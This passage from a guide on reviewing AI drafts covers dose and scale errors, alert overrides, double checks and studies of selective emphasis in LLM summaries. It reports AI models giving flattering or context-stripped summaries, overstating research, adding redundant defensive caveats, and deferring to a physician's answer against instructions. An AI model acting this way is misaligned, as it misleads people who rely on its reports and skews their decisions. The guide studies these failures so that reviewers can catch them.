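In the first error, the model read thousands as millions. Tracing the figure to the filing misses this because the digits 48,600 are there. Recomputing the growth also misses it, because the scale cancels out in the ratio 48,600 ÷ 45,000 = 1.08, or 8% growth. If the model applied the same scale to the whole table, the totals add up too. The table's heading exposes the error because it gives the figures in thousands, which makes the revenue $48.6 million.

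A reviewer who doesn't know how much revenue to expect from a company can still do a range check by comparing the figure with something measured in different units, such as the number of employees. If the company has 210 employees, revenue of $48.6 million is about $231,000 per employee, which is believable. Revenue of $48.6 billion would be about $231 million per employee, which is not.

The second error looks much smaller. A fall of 2 percentage points takes the margin from 7% to 5%, a drop of more than a quarter, while a fall of 2% takes it to 6.86%. If revenue were unchanged, operating income would be $2.43 million in the first case and $3.33 million in the second.

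Now suppose that the company pays $1 million a year in interest and its loan requires operating income of at least three times the interest. The company will breach the loan terms next year according to the filing, but not according to the summary. Anyone who has dealt with the company would probably notice the thousandfold error, but the missing word "points" looks like a matter of style even though it changes the lending decision. A reviewer can catch the omission by writing out the before and after values for every change in a percentage, and by asking the draft's author, or instructing the system, to do the same.

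### Tenfold errors and plausible ranges

A misplaced decimal point or an extra zero makes a dose ten times too high or too low. These errors get past range checks in three common ways, even though the wrong dose looks absurd for most adult drugs and seems easy to catch.

One reason reviewers miss a wrong dose is that it can be normal for another patient. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes a discharge summary in which a transcription service changed 8 units of insulin to 80, and the patient died. Some adults with diabetes need 80 units. In another case, a hospital patient received 150 mg of the epilepsy drug Keppra instead of 1,500 mg and had a seizure that caused permanent damage.

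The problem is worse in children's hospitals, where one patient can weigh more than ten times as much as another. The EMSC Improvement Center's *Key Points on Medication Errors* adds that tenfold errors are more likely in smaller children, for whom the overdose still fits in a single syringe.

A range check can also miss an error when the range depends on the same wrong input as the dose. One of the Pennsylvania patients weighed 5.6 kg, but the record had 67 kg, and the anesthesia team ordered 67 micrograms of the opioid fentanyl. That is exactly 1 microgram per kilogram of the recorded weight, so a per-kilogram limit would not have caught the error. Another patient weighed 108 kg, but someone programmed the heparin pump with 1.08 kg. The rate of 18 units per kilogram per hour was normal, but the pump would have delivered about 19 units an hour instead of 1,944. The weight therefore needs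 its own range check, preferably against the patient's earlier weights. A general range for adults would accept an entry of 86 kg, but comparing it with a weight of 67 kg from last month would at least give someone a reason to check it.

The third problem is that people notice something wrong and carry on. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes a four-year-old girl who needed dalteparin, a drug similar to enoxaparin. Specialists agreed on 100 units per kilogram twice a day. She weighed 15.2 kg, so a doctor calculated a dose of 1,520 units and rounded it to 1,500. The doctor then selected a ready-filled syringe of 15,000 units in the prescribing system, intending to change the dose, but forgot to do so.

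A pharmacist thought the dose seemed high and looked it up, but saw the "15" and took it for 1,500. Several nurses then remarked that the dose was large. Some checked the children's formulary and saw that it was out of range. They gave it anyway, because pharmacy had approved it and a comment in the system read "as per discussion with haematology". The girl received five doses before another nurse recalculated the dose and found the error. A scan showed a new bleed in her brain.

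The blood specialists had discussed the treatment, as the comment said, but they had agreed to 100 units per kilogram and had never seen the figure of 15,000. HSIB distinguishes between checking that a prepared drug matches the prescription and verifying that the prescription is appropriate. In this case, the syringe matched the prescription every time. When a figure is out of range, the reviewer should recompute it from the source before asking who approved it. A phrase such as "discussed with cardiology" in an AI draft is not evidence that the number beside it is correct, even if the discussion took place.

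### How often staff override dose limits

Software can compare every dose with a range, and hospitals have used it for years. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, a review of tenfold errors at a Toronto children's hospital recommended systems that flag doses outside the conventional range, but also found that existing computer systems had let many such errors through. U.S. Pharmacist's *When Poor Math Skills, Inattention Can Do Real Harm* reports that pharmacists intercepted these errors more often than anyone else.

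The largest figures come from infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a programmed rate. Many pumps contain a library of dose limits. A soft limit triggers a warning that the nurse can override, while a hard limit forces the nurse to change the dose or program the pump without the library.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps gave about one alert for every three infusions. Staff overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override, including 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. The other overridable alerts warned of large rate changes, which nurses often make on purpose. All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

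The figures show that a soft limit rarely changes what staff do. But the override rate doesn't measure how often staff miss errors, because many of the overridden doses were probably right for the patient, and the data don't show which ones.

About 3 in every 100 infusions led to what Souza and colleagues call a "good catch", and hard limits accounted for 68% of these. That share is inflated because the study counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch by definition. Nobody knows how many of the original doses would have caused harm, or how often a nurse responded to an alert by leaving the drug library.

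*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* offers more convincing evidence because it reports how far the doses exceeded the limits. It covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit from 2014 to 2016. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum, some at 7 to 29 times the permitted dose. Staff overrode 79% of alerts for soft maximums, but the alerts still led them to reprogram or cancel 2,093 infusions. An alert that people usually ignore can therefore be useful, provided it isn't the only protection.

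Tighter limits would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes this problem at a children's hospital that wanted alerts for implausible weights, partly because staff thought in pounds but dosed in kilograms. Many of its patients weighed very little because of chronic illness, and a growing number were obese, so unusual weights were often correct.

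Even two alerts in a row may not stop an error. In another Pennsylvania case, a pharmacist typed a patient's weight, 72, into the field for the heparin dose, which should have been 12 units per kilogram per hour. The software warned the pharmacist, who overrode the alert. The pump then warned the nurse, who programmed it by hand. The patient received more than 5,000 units in an hour instead of 1,000, though a head scan found no bleeding.

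For AI drafts, this suggests reserving hard limits for values that can't be right, such as a tenfold overdose for the patient's measured weight, and having software hold the draft until someone corrects them. If a value is merely unusual, the software should show the relevant line of the source so that the reviewer can check the value against it instead of just clicking "override".

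## Checking for selective emphasis

Checking a summary sentence by sentence can't reveal a fact that the summary leaves out, as the example of the departing customer showed. It also tends to miss a dropped qualification, because the remaining statement is still true.

A model's answers can be accurate and still leave things out. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' and experts' answers to the same questions about papers on cancer-causing microbes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers and invented or distorted nothing, but GPT-5 left something out of 67 answers and Gemini left something out of 68. Many of these omissions may not have mattered, but checking the answers sentence by sentence would not have found any of them.

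### How often a summary changes the decision

The most direct measurements come from finance. Lee and colleagues used an LLM to reduce 597 documents from large US companies in the S&P 100 to 20 bullet points each, less than 5% of the original length. The documents were 300 management discussions of results from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions.

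Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as investors. Using only the text they were given, they estimated the probability that the share would lose more than 5% in the next quarter, gain more than 5%, or end up in between. Lee and colleagues averaged three readings and took the most probable outcome as the decision, which was bearish, bullish or neutral. They counted a decision flip when the decision based on the summary differed from the one based on the full document:

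flip rate = documents whose decision changed ÷ all documents

A model can also give different answers when it reads the same text twice, so a summary's effect should be judged against that baseline. When the two models reread the full documents, their decisions changed for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls. When they read summaries that GPT-5.4-mini wrote in response to a simple request, their decisions changed for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls. Variation between readings explains only a small part of these changes. Lee and colleagues tested four models as summarizers, and with each one, decisions changed more than twice as often as they did on rereading.

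Some flips happen because a small shift changed which outcome was most probable, so Lee and colleagues also measured how far the probabilities moved. They added up the sizes of the three changes and halved the total. Moving 15 percentage points from neutral to bullish, for example, gives 0.15. The average was 0.153 for the simple summaries of filings and 0.050 for rereading, so the summaries moved the probabilities about three times as far.

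Longer summaries did not solve the problem. On a subset of 150 documents, Lee and colleagues varied the length from 5 to 40 bullet points, and flips stayed well above the floor even at 40.

No human investor took part, so the flip rates may not apply to people. An analyst who follows the company might already know about a problem that the summary omits, while a hurried one might rely on the summary more than a model does. A flip shows that the summary and the full document led the same reader to different conclusions, but it doesn't prove that the new decision was worse.

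### Facts that lose their context

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues used a model to split the documents into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main investment signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts change how a reader should interpret a headline fact, for example by adding a caveat, an offsetting loss or a comparison with last year. The third group, boilerplate, is everything else.

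Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the simple summaries. The drop was smaller for earnings calls, which are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullet points.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the missing context had caused the flips. They took summaries that had flipped a decision, added the omitted context facts and had the model reread them. For filings, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in only 16–19%, so the extra length can't explain the whole effect. For calls, the figures were 33% with context and 19–27% with the other facts. Missing context is evidently one cause of flips, but most flips remained after the context was added back.

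For example, on a Lockheed Martin earnings call, management said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile defense system, was still too fluid to quantify. It also warned that older programs could have further problems despite the charges it had already taken on them. GPT-5.4-mini's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and omitted the warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summary included both the warning and the uncertainty about Golden Dome. The Gemini reader was neutral after reading either the full call or DeepSeek's summary, but bullish after reading GPT-5.4-mini's.

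### Better instructions and rival summaries

Lee and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the flips. In one, they used a more detailed prompt, where they told the model what decision the reader would make and asked it to keep the comparison that gives each number its meaning, along with any caveat that would change the interpretation.

In another approach, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each wrote a summary using the detailed prompt. An AI agent then looked up the points where the summaries disagreed and chose the one that overstated the source less. The agent could not edit the summaries because its edits had made the results worse in early trials.

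| What the reader received | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Summary from a simple request | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' simple summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary from the detailed prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two rival summaries, after an audit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

For filings, the detailed prompt achieved most of the improvement at little extra cost, and the audit's further gain over the prompt could be due to chance. For calls, the prompt's gain could also be due to chance, and the audit's gain over a simple request was statistically significant with only one of the two readers. Even the best method left about three times as many flips as rereading did.

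Lee and colleagues also tested the audited summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. The correlation between forecasts and actual returns was 8.3% higher with audited summaries than with the full documents, and 23.8% higher than with simple summaries. By those figures, the correlation was about 13% lower with simple summaries than with the full documents. This suggests that the context missing from simple summaries was useful for predicting returns, but the paper gives no absolute correlations, so the practical benefit is hard to judge.

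### Research summaries that claim too much

A research summary can mislead by leaving out the limits of a finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The paper counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the quantity or group it applied to, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

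One original text reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the comparison with placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

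The table gives the share of summaries with a broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts. Of the original abstracts, 20% had one.

| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
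| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |

Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse and, across the study, roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. In contrast, the detailed prompt that Lee and colleagues used reduced flips. The two studies measured different things, but prompts should probably specify what to keep, since a general request for accuracy may not help.

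Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the LLMs as for the experts. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so shortening a text does not inevitably produce broad conclusions.

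Some of the counted changes are probably harmless. One report said that caffeinated coffee "did not" cause significantly more extra heartbeats, and a summary changed this to "does not". Few readers would act differently because of that change. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims. But readers may interpret an unquantified statement such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" in different ways. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and LLMs differ in how they interpret such statements.

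All ten models are now old, but newer ones still overstate research. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six current systems, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers that the models had not seen in training and could not find by searching, so the correct answer was that each question was still open.

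GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as open when it had to answer yes or no, but its ordinary answers made this clear for only 8%. Most of the other answers described the question as open but presented related work as having already answered most of it. Of the 43 claims by models that a cited paper answered all or nearly all of the question, 34 were wrong. When asked separately to check the papers, the models rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

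The models could therefore usually recognize the overstatement but made it anyway when writing a full answer. In a comparison of 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers, so a better model may not remove the problem. A reviewer can use this gap by asking the system a narrow yes-or-no question about the point that matters and comparing the reply with the draft.

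### News, reviews and what people buy

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2026) studies framing, which means choosing, omitting or wording facts in a way that conveys a particular interpretation. Its benchmark, FIFO, contains 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The 27 systems that wrote them range from early models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2 to GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, and none is recent.

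In one example, a human-written summary reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A system's summary of the same article described a "growing scandal" over meat products. Both summaries may be consistent with the facts, but the second also pushes readers toward a particular reaction.

By FIFO's measure, 31% of the human summaries of health and science news were framed, as were about 53% of those on political news. Many of the larger models exceeded the human rate in health and science, and nearly all did in politics. Three GPT models labelled the summaries, and the researchers adjusted the results using expert labels for 320 summaries. The experts saw framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had labelled unframed, so the comparison is only approximate.

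In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested whether such shifts affect people. They first compared the tone of Amazon reviews and broadcast interviews with the tone of summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-mini, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. On average, 26.42% of the summaries changed the tone between positive, neutral and negative. The rates ranged from 14.5% for Llama-3-8B on reviews to 45.9% for Qwen3-4B on interviews.

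Seventy people then read either original reviews or LLM summaries and decided whether they would buy the product. After reading a summary, they said they would buy in 84% of cases, compared with 52% after an original review, and they were willing to pay 4.5% more. This is good evidence that a change of emphasis can alter human decisions, at least when the products are inexpensive and no real money is at stake.

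The researchers deliberately chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive, so the study does not show what a typical summary does. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that only about 4% of the first four models' summaries of Amazon reviews made such a change. The most common change in sentiment was from positive to neutral.

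The published abstract leaves out this condition and states that people are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an LLM's summary. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* opens with the same claim and explains only further down how the researchers chose the examples. The 32 is also a difference in percentage points; in relative terms, people were about 60% more likely to buy. People produce selective emphasis too, and a reader who used either text to predict the effect of AI summaries on sales would be badly misled.

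### Too many caveats, and omissions that don't matter

Models can also add caution that the source doesn't support. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from research papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost no unsupported qualifications. No model added unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish the text.

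Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected overstated claims, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. A reviewer who looks only for missing caveats could mistake a draft with redundant caveats for a careful one. If an AI-written credit summary warns that a company "may face liquidity pressure", the reviewer should be able to find the basis for that warning in the filing.

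Some omissions have little effect on what the reader does. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied systems that drop information that matters for a decision because they have stored a user's preference for short answers. GPT-6 Luna played a non-expert user who read the answers and made a plan. Its plans were harmful in 20% of cases in the baseline condition and 23% in the worst other condition, and most of the differences were small enough to be chance.

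This is probably because the reader was a capable model, which could fill in missing information from its own knowledge. A model can do that for general medical or financial advice, but not for a fact that appears only in the source, such as that a particular customer left. A human non-expert may lack the general knowledge too.

### A procedure for finding omissions

Since the problem lies in what the summary leaves out, the reviewer has to begin with the source:

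1. Write down the decision, then list the facts in the source that bear on it, each with its qualification. Do this before reading the summary.
2. Mark each fact on the list as present in the summary, present without its qualification, or missing.
3. Go through the summary's main claims and look for missing caveats and comparisons.
4. Compare a second summary, preferably by a different model, and look up every important difference in the source.
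5. Put the missing facts back and ask whether the decision would change.

For many decisions, the list needs only five to ten facts. The reviewer can use the standing list of topics described earlier, such as debt and dependence on one customer, to decide where to look. Bad news is often in the cash flow statement, notes and discussion of risks in a company filing, or in the limitations and table of side effects in a research paper. Having the source open beside the summary makes all the steps quicker.

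It matters whether a reviewer reads the source or the summary first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people read Amazon's AI summaries and user reviews in different orders. Whichever they read first anchored their opinion of the product, and only user reviews could displace an earlier impression. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones, and participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. So a reviewer who has already read the summary should still read the source, but may find it harder to notice what the summary left out.

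For step 3, it helps to ask the same questions of every claim. If a number has gone up, the reviewer should ask what it was before, what caused the rise and whether it will last. If a treatment worked, the reviewer should ask in whom, for how long and compared with what. An answer that is in the source but not in the summary may be a missing qualification. The dulaglutide summary specifies the patients but omits the duration and the comparison.

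A second summary is useful because models select different facts. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, summaries of the same document by two models led to different decisions about a quarter of the time. Where the summaries disagree, the reviewer knows to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both summaries can leave out the same fact. The study of cancer papers found that models tended to omit the same information. The reviewer's own list protects better against these shared omissions.

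Step 5 keeps reviewers from demanding that the summary include everything. The summary can omit a fact that would not change the decision, alone or together with other missing facts.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's revenue rises 12%, from $200 million to a record $224 million. A business it acquired during the year contributes 9 of the 12 percentage points, so the rest of the company grows by only 3%. Operating cash flow, the cash its operations bring in, falls 30%, from $30 million to $21 million. A customer that accounts for a quarter of sales is leaving. The company has also opened a distribution center and raised its dividend by 5%, and management expects healthy demand.

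A bank is deciding whether to renew a loan on which the company repays $18 million a year. Here is a flattering summary of the filing:

> Revenue rose 12% to a record $224 million. Operations generated $21 million in cash. The company completed an acquisition, opened a distribution center and raised its dividend by 5%. Management expects demand to remain healthy.

Here is a fair one:

> Revenue rose 12% to $224 million, but 9 of those 12 percentage points came from an acquisition. Operating cash flow fell 30% to $21 million. A customer that provides a quarter of sales is leaving. The dividend rose 5%.

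Both are 35 words long, so lack of space doesn't excuse the flattering one. Every statement in it is true, and a sentence-by-sentence check would confirm them all. A reviewer who had listed the important facts first would get a different result:

| Fact on the reviewer's list | Flattering summary | Fair summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue rose 12%, 9 points of it from an acquisition | Present without its qualification | Present |
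| Operating cash flow fell 30% to $21 million | Present without the comparison | Present |
| A customer with a quarter of sales is leaving | Missing | Present |

Only one of the three facts is missing entirely. The flattering summary mentions the acquisition and the cash flow, so a reviewer who searched for those words would find them and might mark both facts as covered. But the summary omits the link between the acquisition and the growth, and last year's cash flow figure.

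The last step is to check whether the full facts would change the decision. According to the flattering summary, $21 million in cash flow covers the $18 million in repayments, so the bank would probably renew the loan. If cash flow falls by a quarter when the customer leaves, it will be $15.75 million, which is $2.25 million less than the repayments. The true shortfall could well be larger, because the company still has to pay rent and other fixed costs. If the bank knew all this, it would probably refuse or ask for different terms, so the flattering summary causes a decision flip.

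Restoring the omitted facts one at a time shows which matters most to the bank. With only the acquisition restored, the cash still covers the repayments. The 30% fall is a warning, because another fall of the same size would leave $14.7 million, but the cash covers the repayments for now. The departing customer alone is enough to reverse the decision, so a summary with room for only one of the three facts should mention the customer's departure.

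### The objection that no summary is neutral

Every summary requires choosing what to leave out, so "selective emphasis" may not be a fault but just a name for choices the reviewer would have made differently. Even the human summaries in FIFO often contained framing.

A peer reviewer of the study of Amazon reviews and interviews objected that a shift in emphasis or tone could be "reasonable editorial judgment". Alessa and colleagues replied that they had chosen tasks where such judgment should mostly not apply, because a summary of a product review should keep the reviewer's opinion, and in an interview "all parts are equally valid". The area chair, who oversaw the peer review, accepted the point about product reviews but not the one about interviews, reasoning that there would be no point in summarizing an interview if all its parts were equally valid.

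The area chair was right about that, because a summary that gives equal weight to everything is no use to anyone. A better reply is that a summary can be judged against a stated decision. Lee and colleagues call a summary faithful if it leads the reader to the same decision as the full source. By this definition, the writer can leave out most of the source, and the reviewer has a reason to object to some omissions and not others. For example, a summary for the bank can leave out the distribution center but has to mention the departing customer.

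A summary can be faithful in this sense without being balanced. If a filing contains mostly bad news, a summary with equal amounts of good and bad news is slanted. In their detailed prompt, Lee and colleagues told the model not to force neutrality when the source clearly leaned one way.

The standard is limited because a summary that is faithful for one decision may fail for another. An investor asked to pay a high price for fast growth needs to know first that the acquisition produced most of it, but this matters less to the bank. If nobody knows what a summary will be used for, a reviewer can't say with much confidence which omissions are faults. The practical solution is to state the purpose at the top, so that readers making a different decision know to go back to the source.

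Two careful readers may also disagree about what the full source supports. The models in the finance study changed their decision on 6–7% of documents when they simply reread them. When a decision is that close, a change is weak evidence of a problem with the summary, and the reviewer should tell the reader that the evidence is closely balanced.

Finally, the source itself may be slanted. Management writes the company's filing and can choose which results to put first, and a faithful summary will reproduce that choice. To find the slant, reviewers need outside material, such as a competitor's results or an independent analyst's report.

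## Arranging the review so that reviewers catch more

Reviewers who know every check described so far may still skip many of them when busy. Whoever designs the review can make that less likely by choosing what reviewers see, in what order, and how many drafts they get. The table lists the main designs.

| Design | How it works | Main cost | Usual way it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging first | Reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's | Extra time on every case | Reviewers drop a right answer when the AI disagrees |
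| Independent check by a second person | The second person works out the result without seeing the first one | A second person's time | The second person sees the first answer |
| Checklist of named figures | The reviewer confirms each listed figure against the source | Time per item | People tick items they haven't checked |
| Source links | Each claim comes with the passage it is based on | Software, and time to read | Nobody opens the link, or the passage lacks context |
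| Marking doubtful passages | Software highlights or colors statements that may be wrong | Software and false alarms | Reviewers relax where there is no warning |
| Limits on volume and pace | Each reviewer gets a maximum number of drafts | More staff or fewer drafts | The extra time doesn't go into checking |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. In the best-known early test with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

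| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forced to think first | 57% | 27% |

Designs that forced people to think raised their success rate more than threefold when the AI was wrong and did not lower it overall. But people who never saw the wrong suggestion did far better on the same meals, so the designs removed only part of the harm. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

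A recent trial with physicians found no such advantage to answering before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Those who answered first and then revised scored 82% on average, and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among physicians who followed the instructions.

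These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The AI alone scored close to 90% and physicians without it scored 75%, so deferring to it usually helped. The AI's advice also contained no planted errors, so the trial measured the quality of the answers rather than how many errors physicians caught. Judging before seeing the AI's answer is most useful when a wrong answer from the AI would do serious harm and the reviewer has a fair chance of getting the answer right alone.

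Everett and colleagues also found that the physician's answer influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answer and 3% of the time when it had not. The AI showed this influence despite instructions to disregard the physician's answer. A system that compares the two answers should therefore generate the AI's before the AI receives the reviewer's.

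*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs meant to force people to think failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly with people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking.

Writing a complete version of a document before reviewing the AI draft would take up the time the draft was meant to save. Reviewers can instead write down the few points that matter most, such as the diagnosis, the dose and the follow-up, before opening the draft. Wang and colleagues' experiment on Amazon reviews gives an idea of how much this order matters. AI summaries shifted people's attitude to a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they came before the user reviews, but by about 0.4 points when they came after.

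Splitting a question into parts can also help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped them on the questions the model got right and made no meaningful difference on those it got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

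Reviewers can also get a specific question instead of a blank form. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI drafts and the plans behind them. Questions about the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Participants found "what if" questions more helpful, but these worked less well, and asking both kinds may have been worse than asking about assumptions alone. Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Reviewers' preferences are therefore a poor basis for choosing a design. For a drug order, one good question might be "Which weight does this dose assume, and when did someone measure it?"

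### A second person

The best evidence on second checks comes from medicine, because many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. One of the three found that the odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses checked. Another found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that double checking reduces errors or harm.

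The good-quality study without a significant difference was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Even with a double check, only 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% with a single check. For the wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. The differences are large, but the dose result could be due to chance, and the two groups handled different drugs. Some junior nurses failed to correct a senior colleague's error.

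In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses almost always did one. But only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse told the other something that could influence the result.

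Where the policy required a double check, checked doses did not have significantly fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Where the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses who choose to double-check may give the check more attention or be more careful in general, and the study can't separate these explanations. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

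The ward study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence on whether such checks work. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' reply to the review, recommends keeping independent checks but using them judiciously. That seems right, since the evidence is mainly against the primed checks that hospitals do in practice.

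### Why a second look at the same answer adds little

Suppose the first reviewer of the enoxaparin note asks a colleague, "86 kilos, so 86 milligrams, right?" The colleague multiplies 86 by 1 and agrees. Both have relied on the same wrong weight without opening the chart. The colleague may also assume that the first reviewer checked the weight, and the first reviewer feels safer because the colleague agreed.

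A formula shows how much this matters. If one reviewer misses a share m1 of the errors and another misses m2, the share that both miss is

m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the two miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the joint miss rate minus m1·m2, divided by the square root in the formula.

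If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 9% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 9% + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.7) = 19.5%.

| Correlation | Errors both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The second reviewer costs the same in every row, but at a correlation of 0.5 is only half as useful as an independent one.

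Keeping the reviewers apart doesn't eliminate the correlation, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that half the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall. Even if they never speak, both will miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% of the total, which gives a correlation of about 0.19.

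The spreadsheet experiment described earlier shows the same effect. If the students' misses had been independent, groups of three would have missed about 5% of the errors, but they missed 17%. Two reviewers with different knowledge or different material should do better than two similar ones.

To check the enoxaparin dose independently, the second person calculates it from the chart and the dosing rule without seeing the draft. Someone then compares their result, 68 mg, with the draft's 86 mg. When the two results differ, both people go back to the chart. They shouldn't accept the more senior person's answer by default.

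At 6.4 minutes each, a second check on 100 letters a day would take almost 11 hours. If only ten of the letters contain a high-alert drug, checking just those doses would take about an hour. (The time comes from nurses at the bedside, so checking a figure in a document may well be quicker.)

### A checklist tied to named figures

Checklist entries should specify what the reviewer has to do, rather than just say "medication reviewed". For example, the reviewer can't complete "Weight in the chart: ___ kg, measured on ___" without opening the chart. The entries should come from the list of decisive statements described earlier. For enoxaparin, they would be the weight, the reason for treatment, the creatinine clearance and the recalculated dose.

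People often skip the checks that take the most work. In one study that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, researchers watched nurses at a children's hospital give 2,000 doses. The nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. A manager who looked only at the average across all steps would have missed this.

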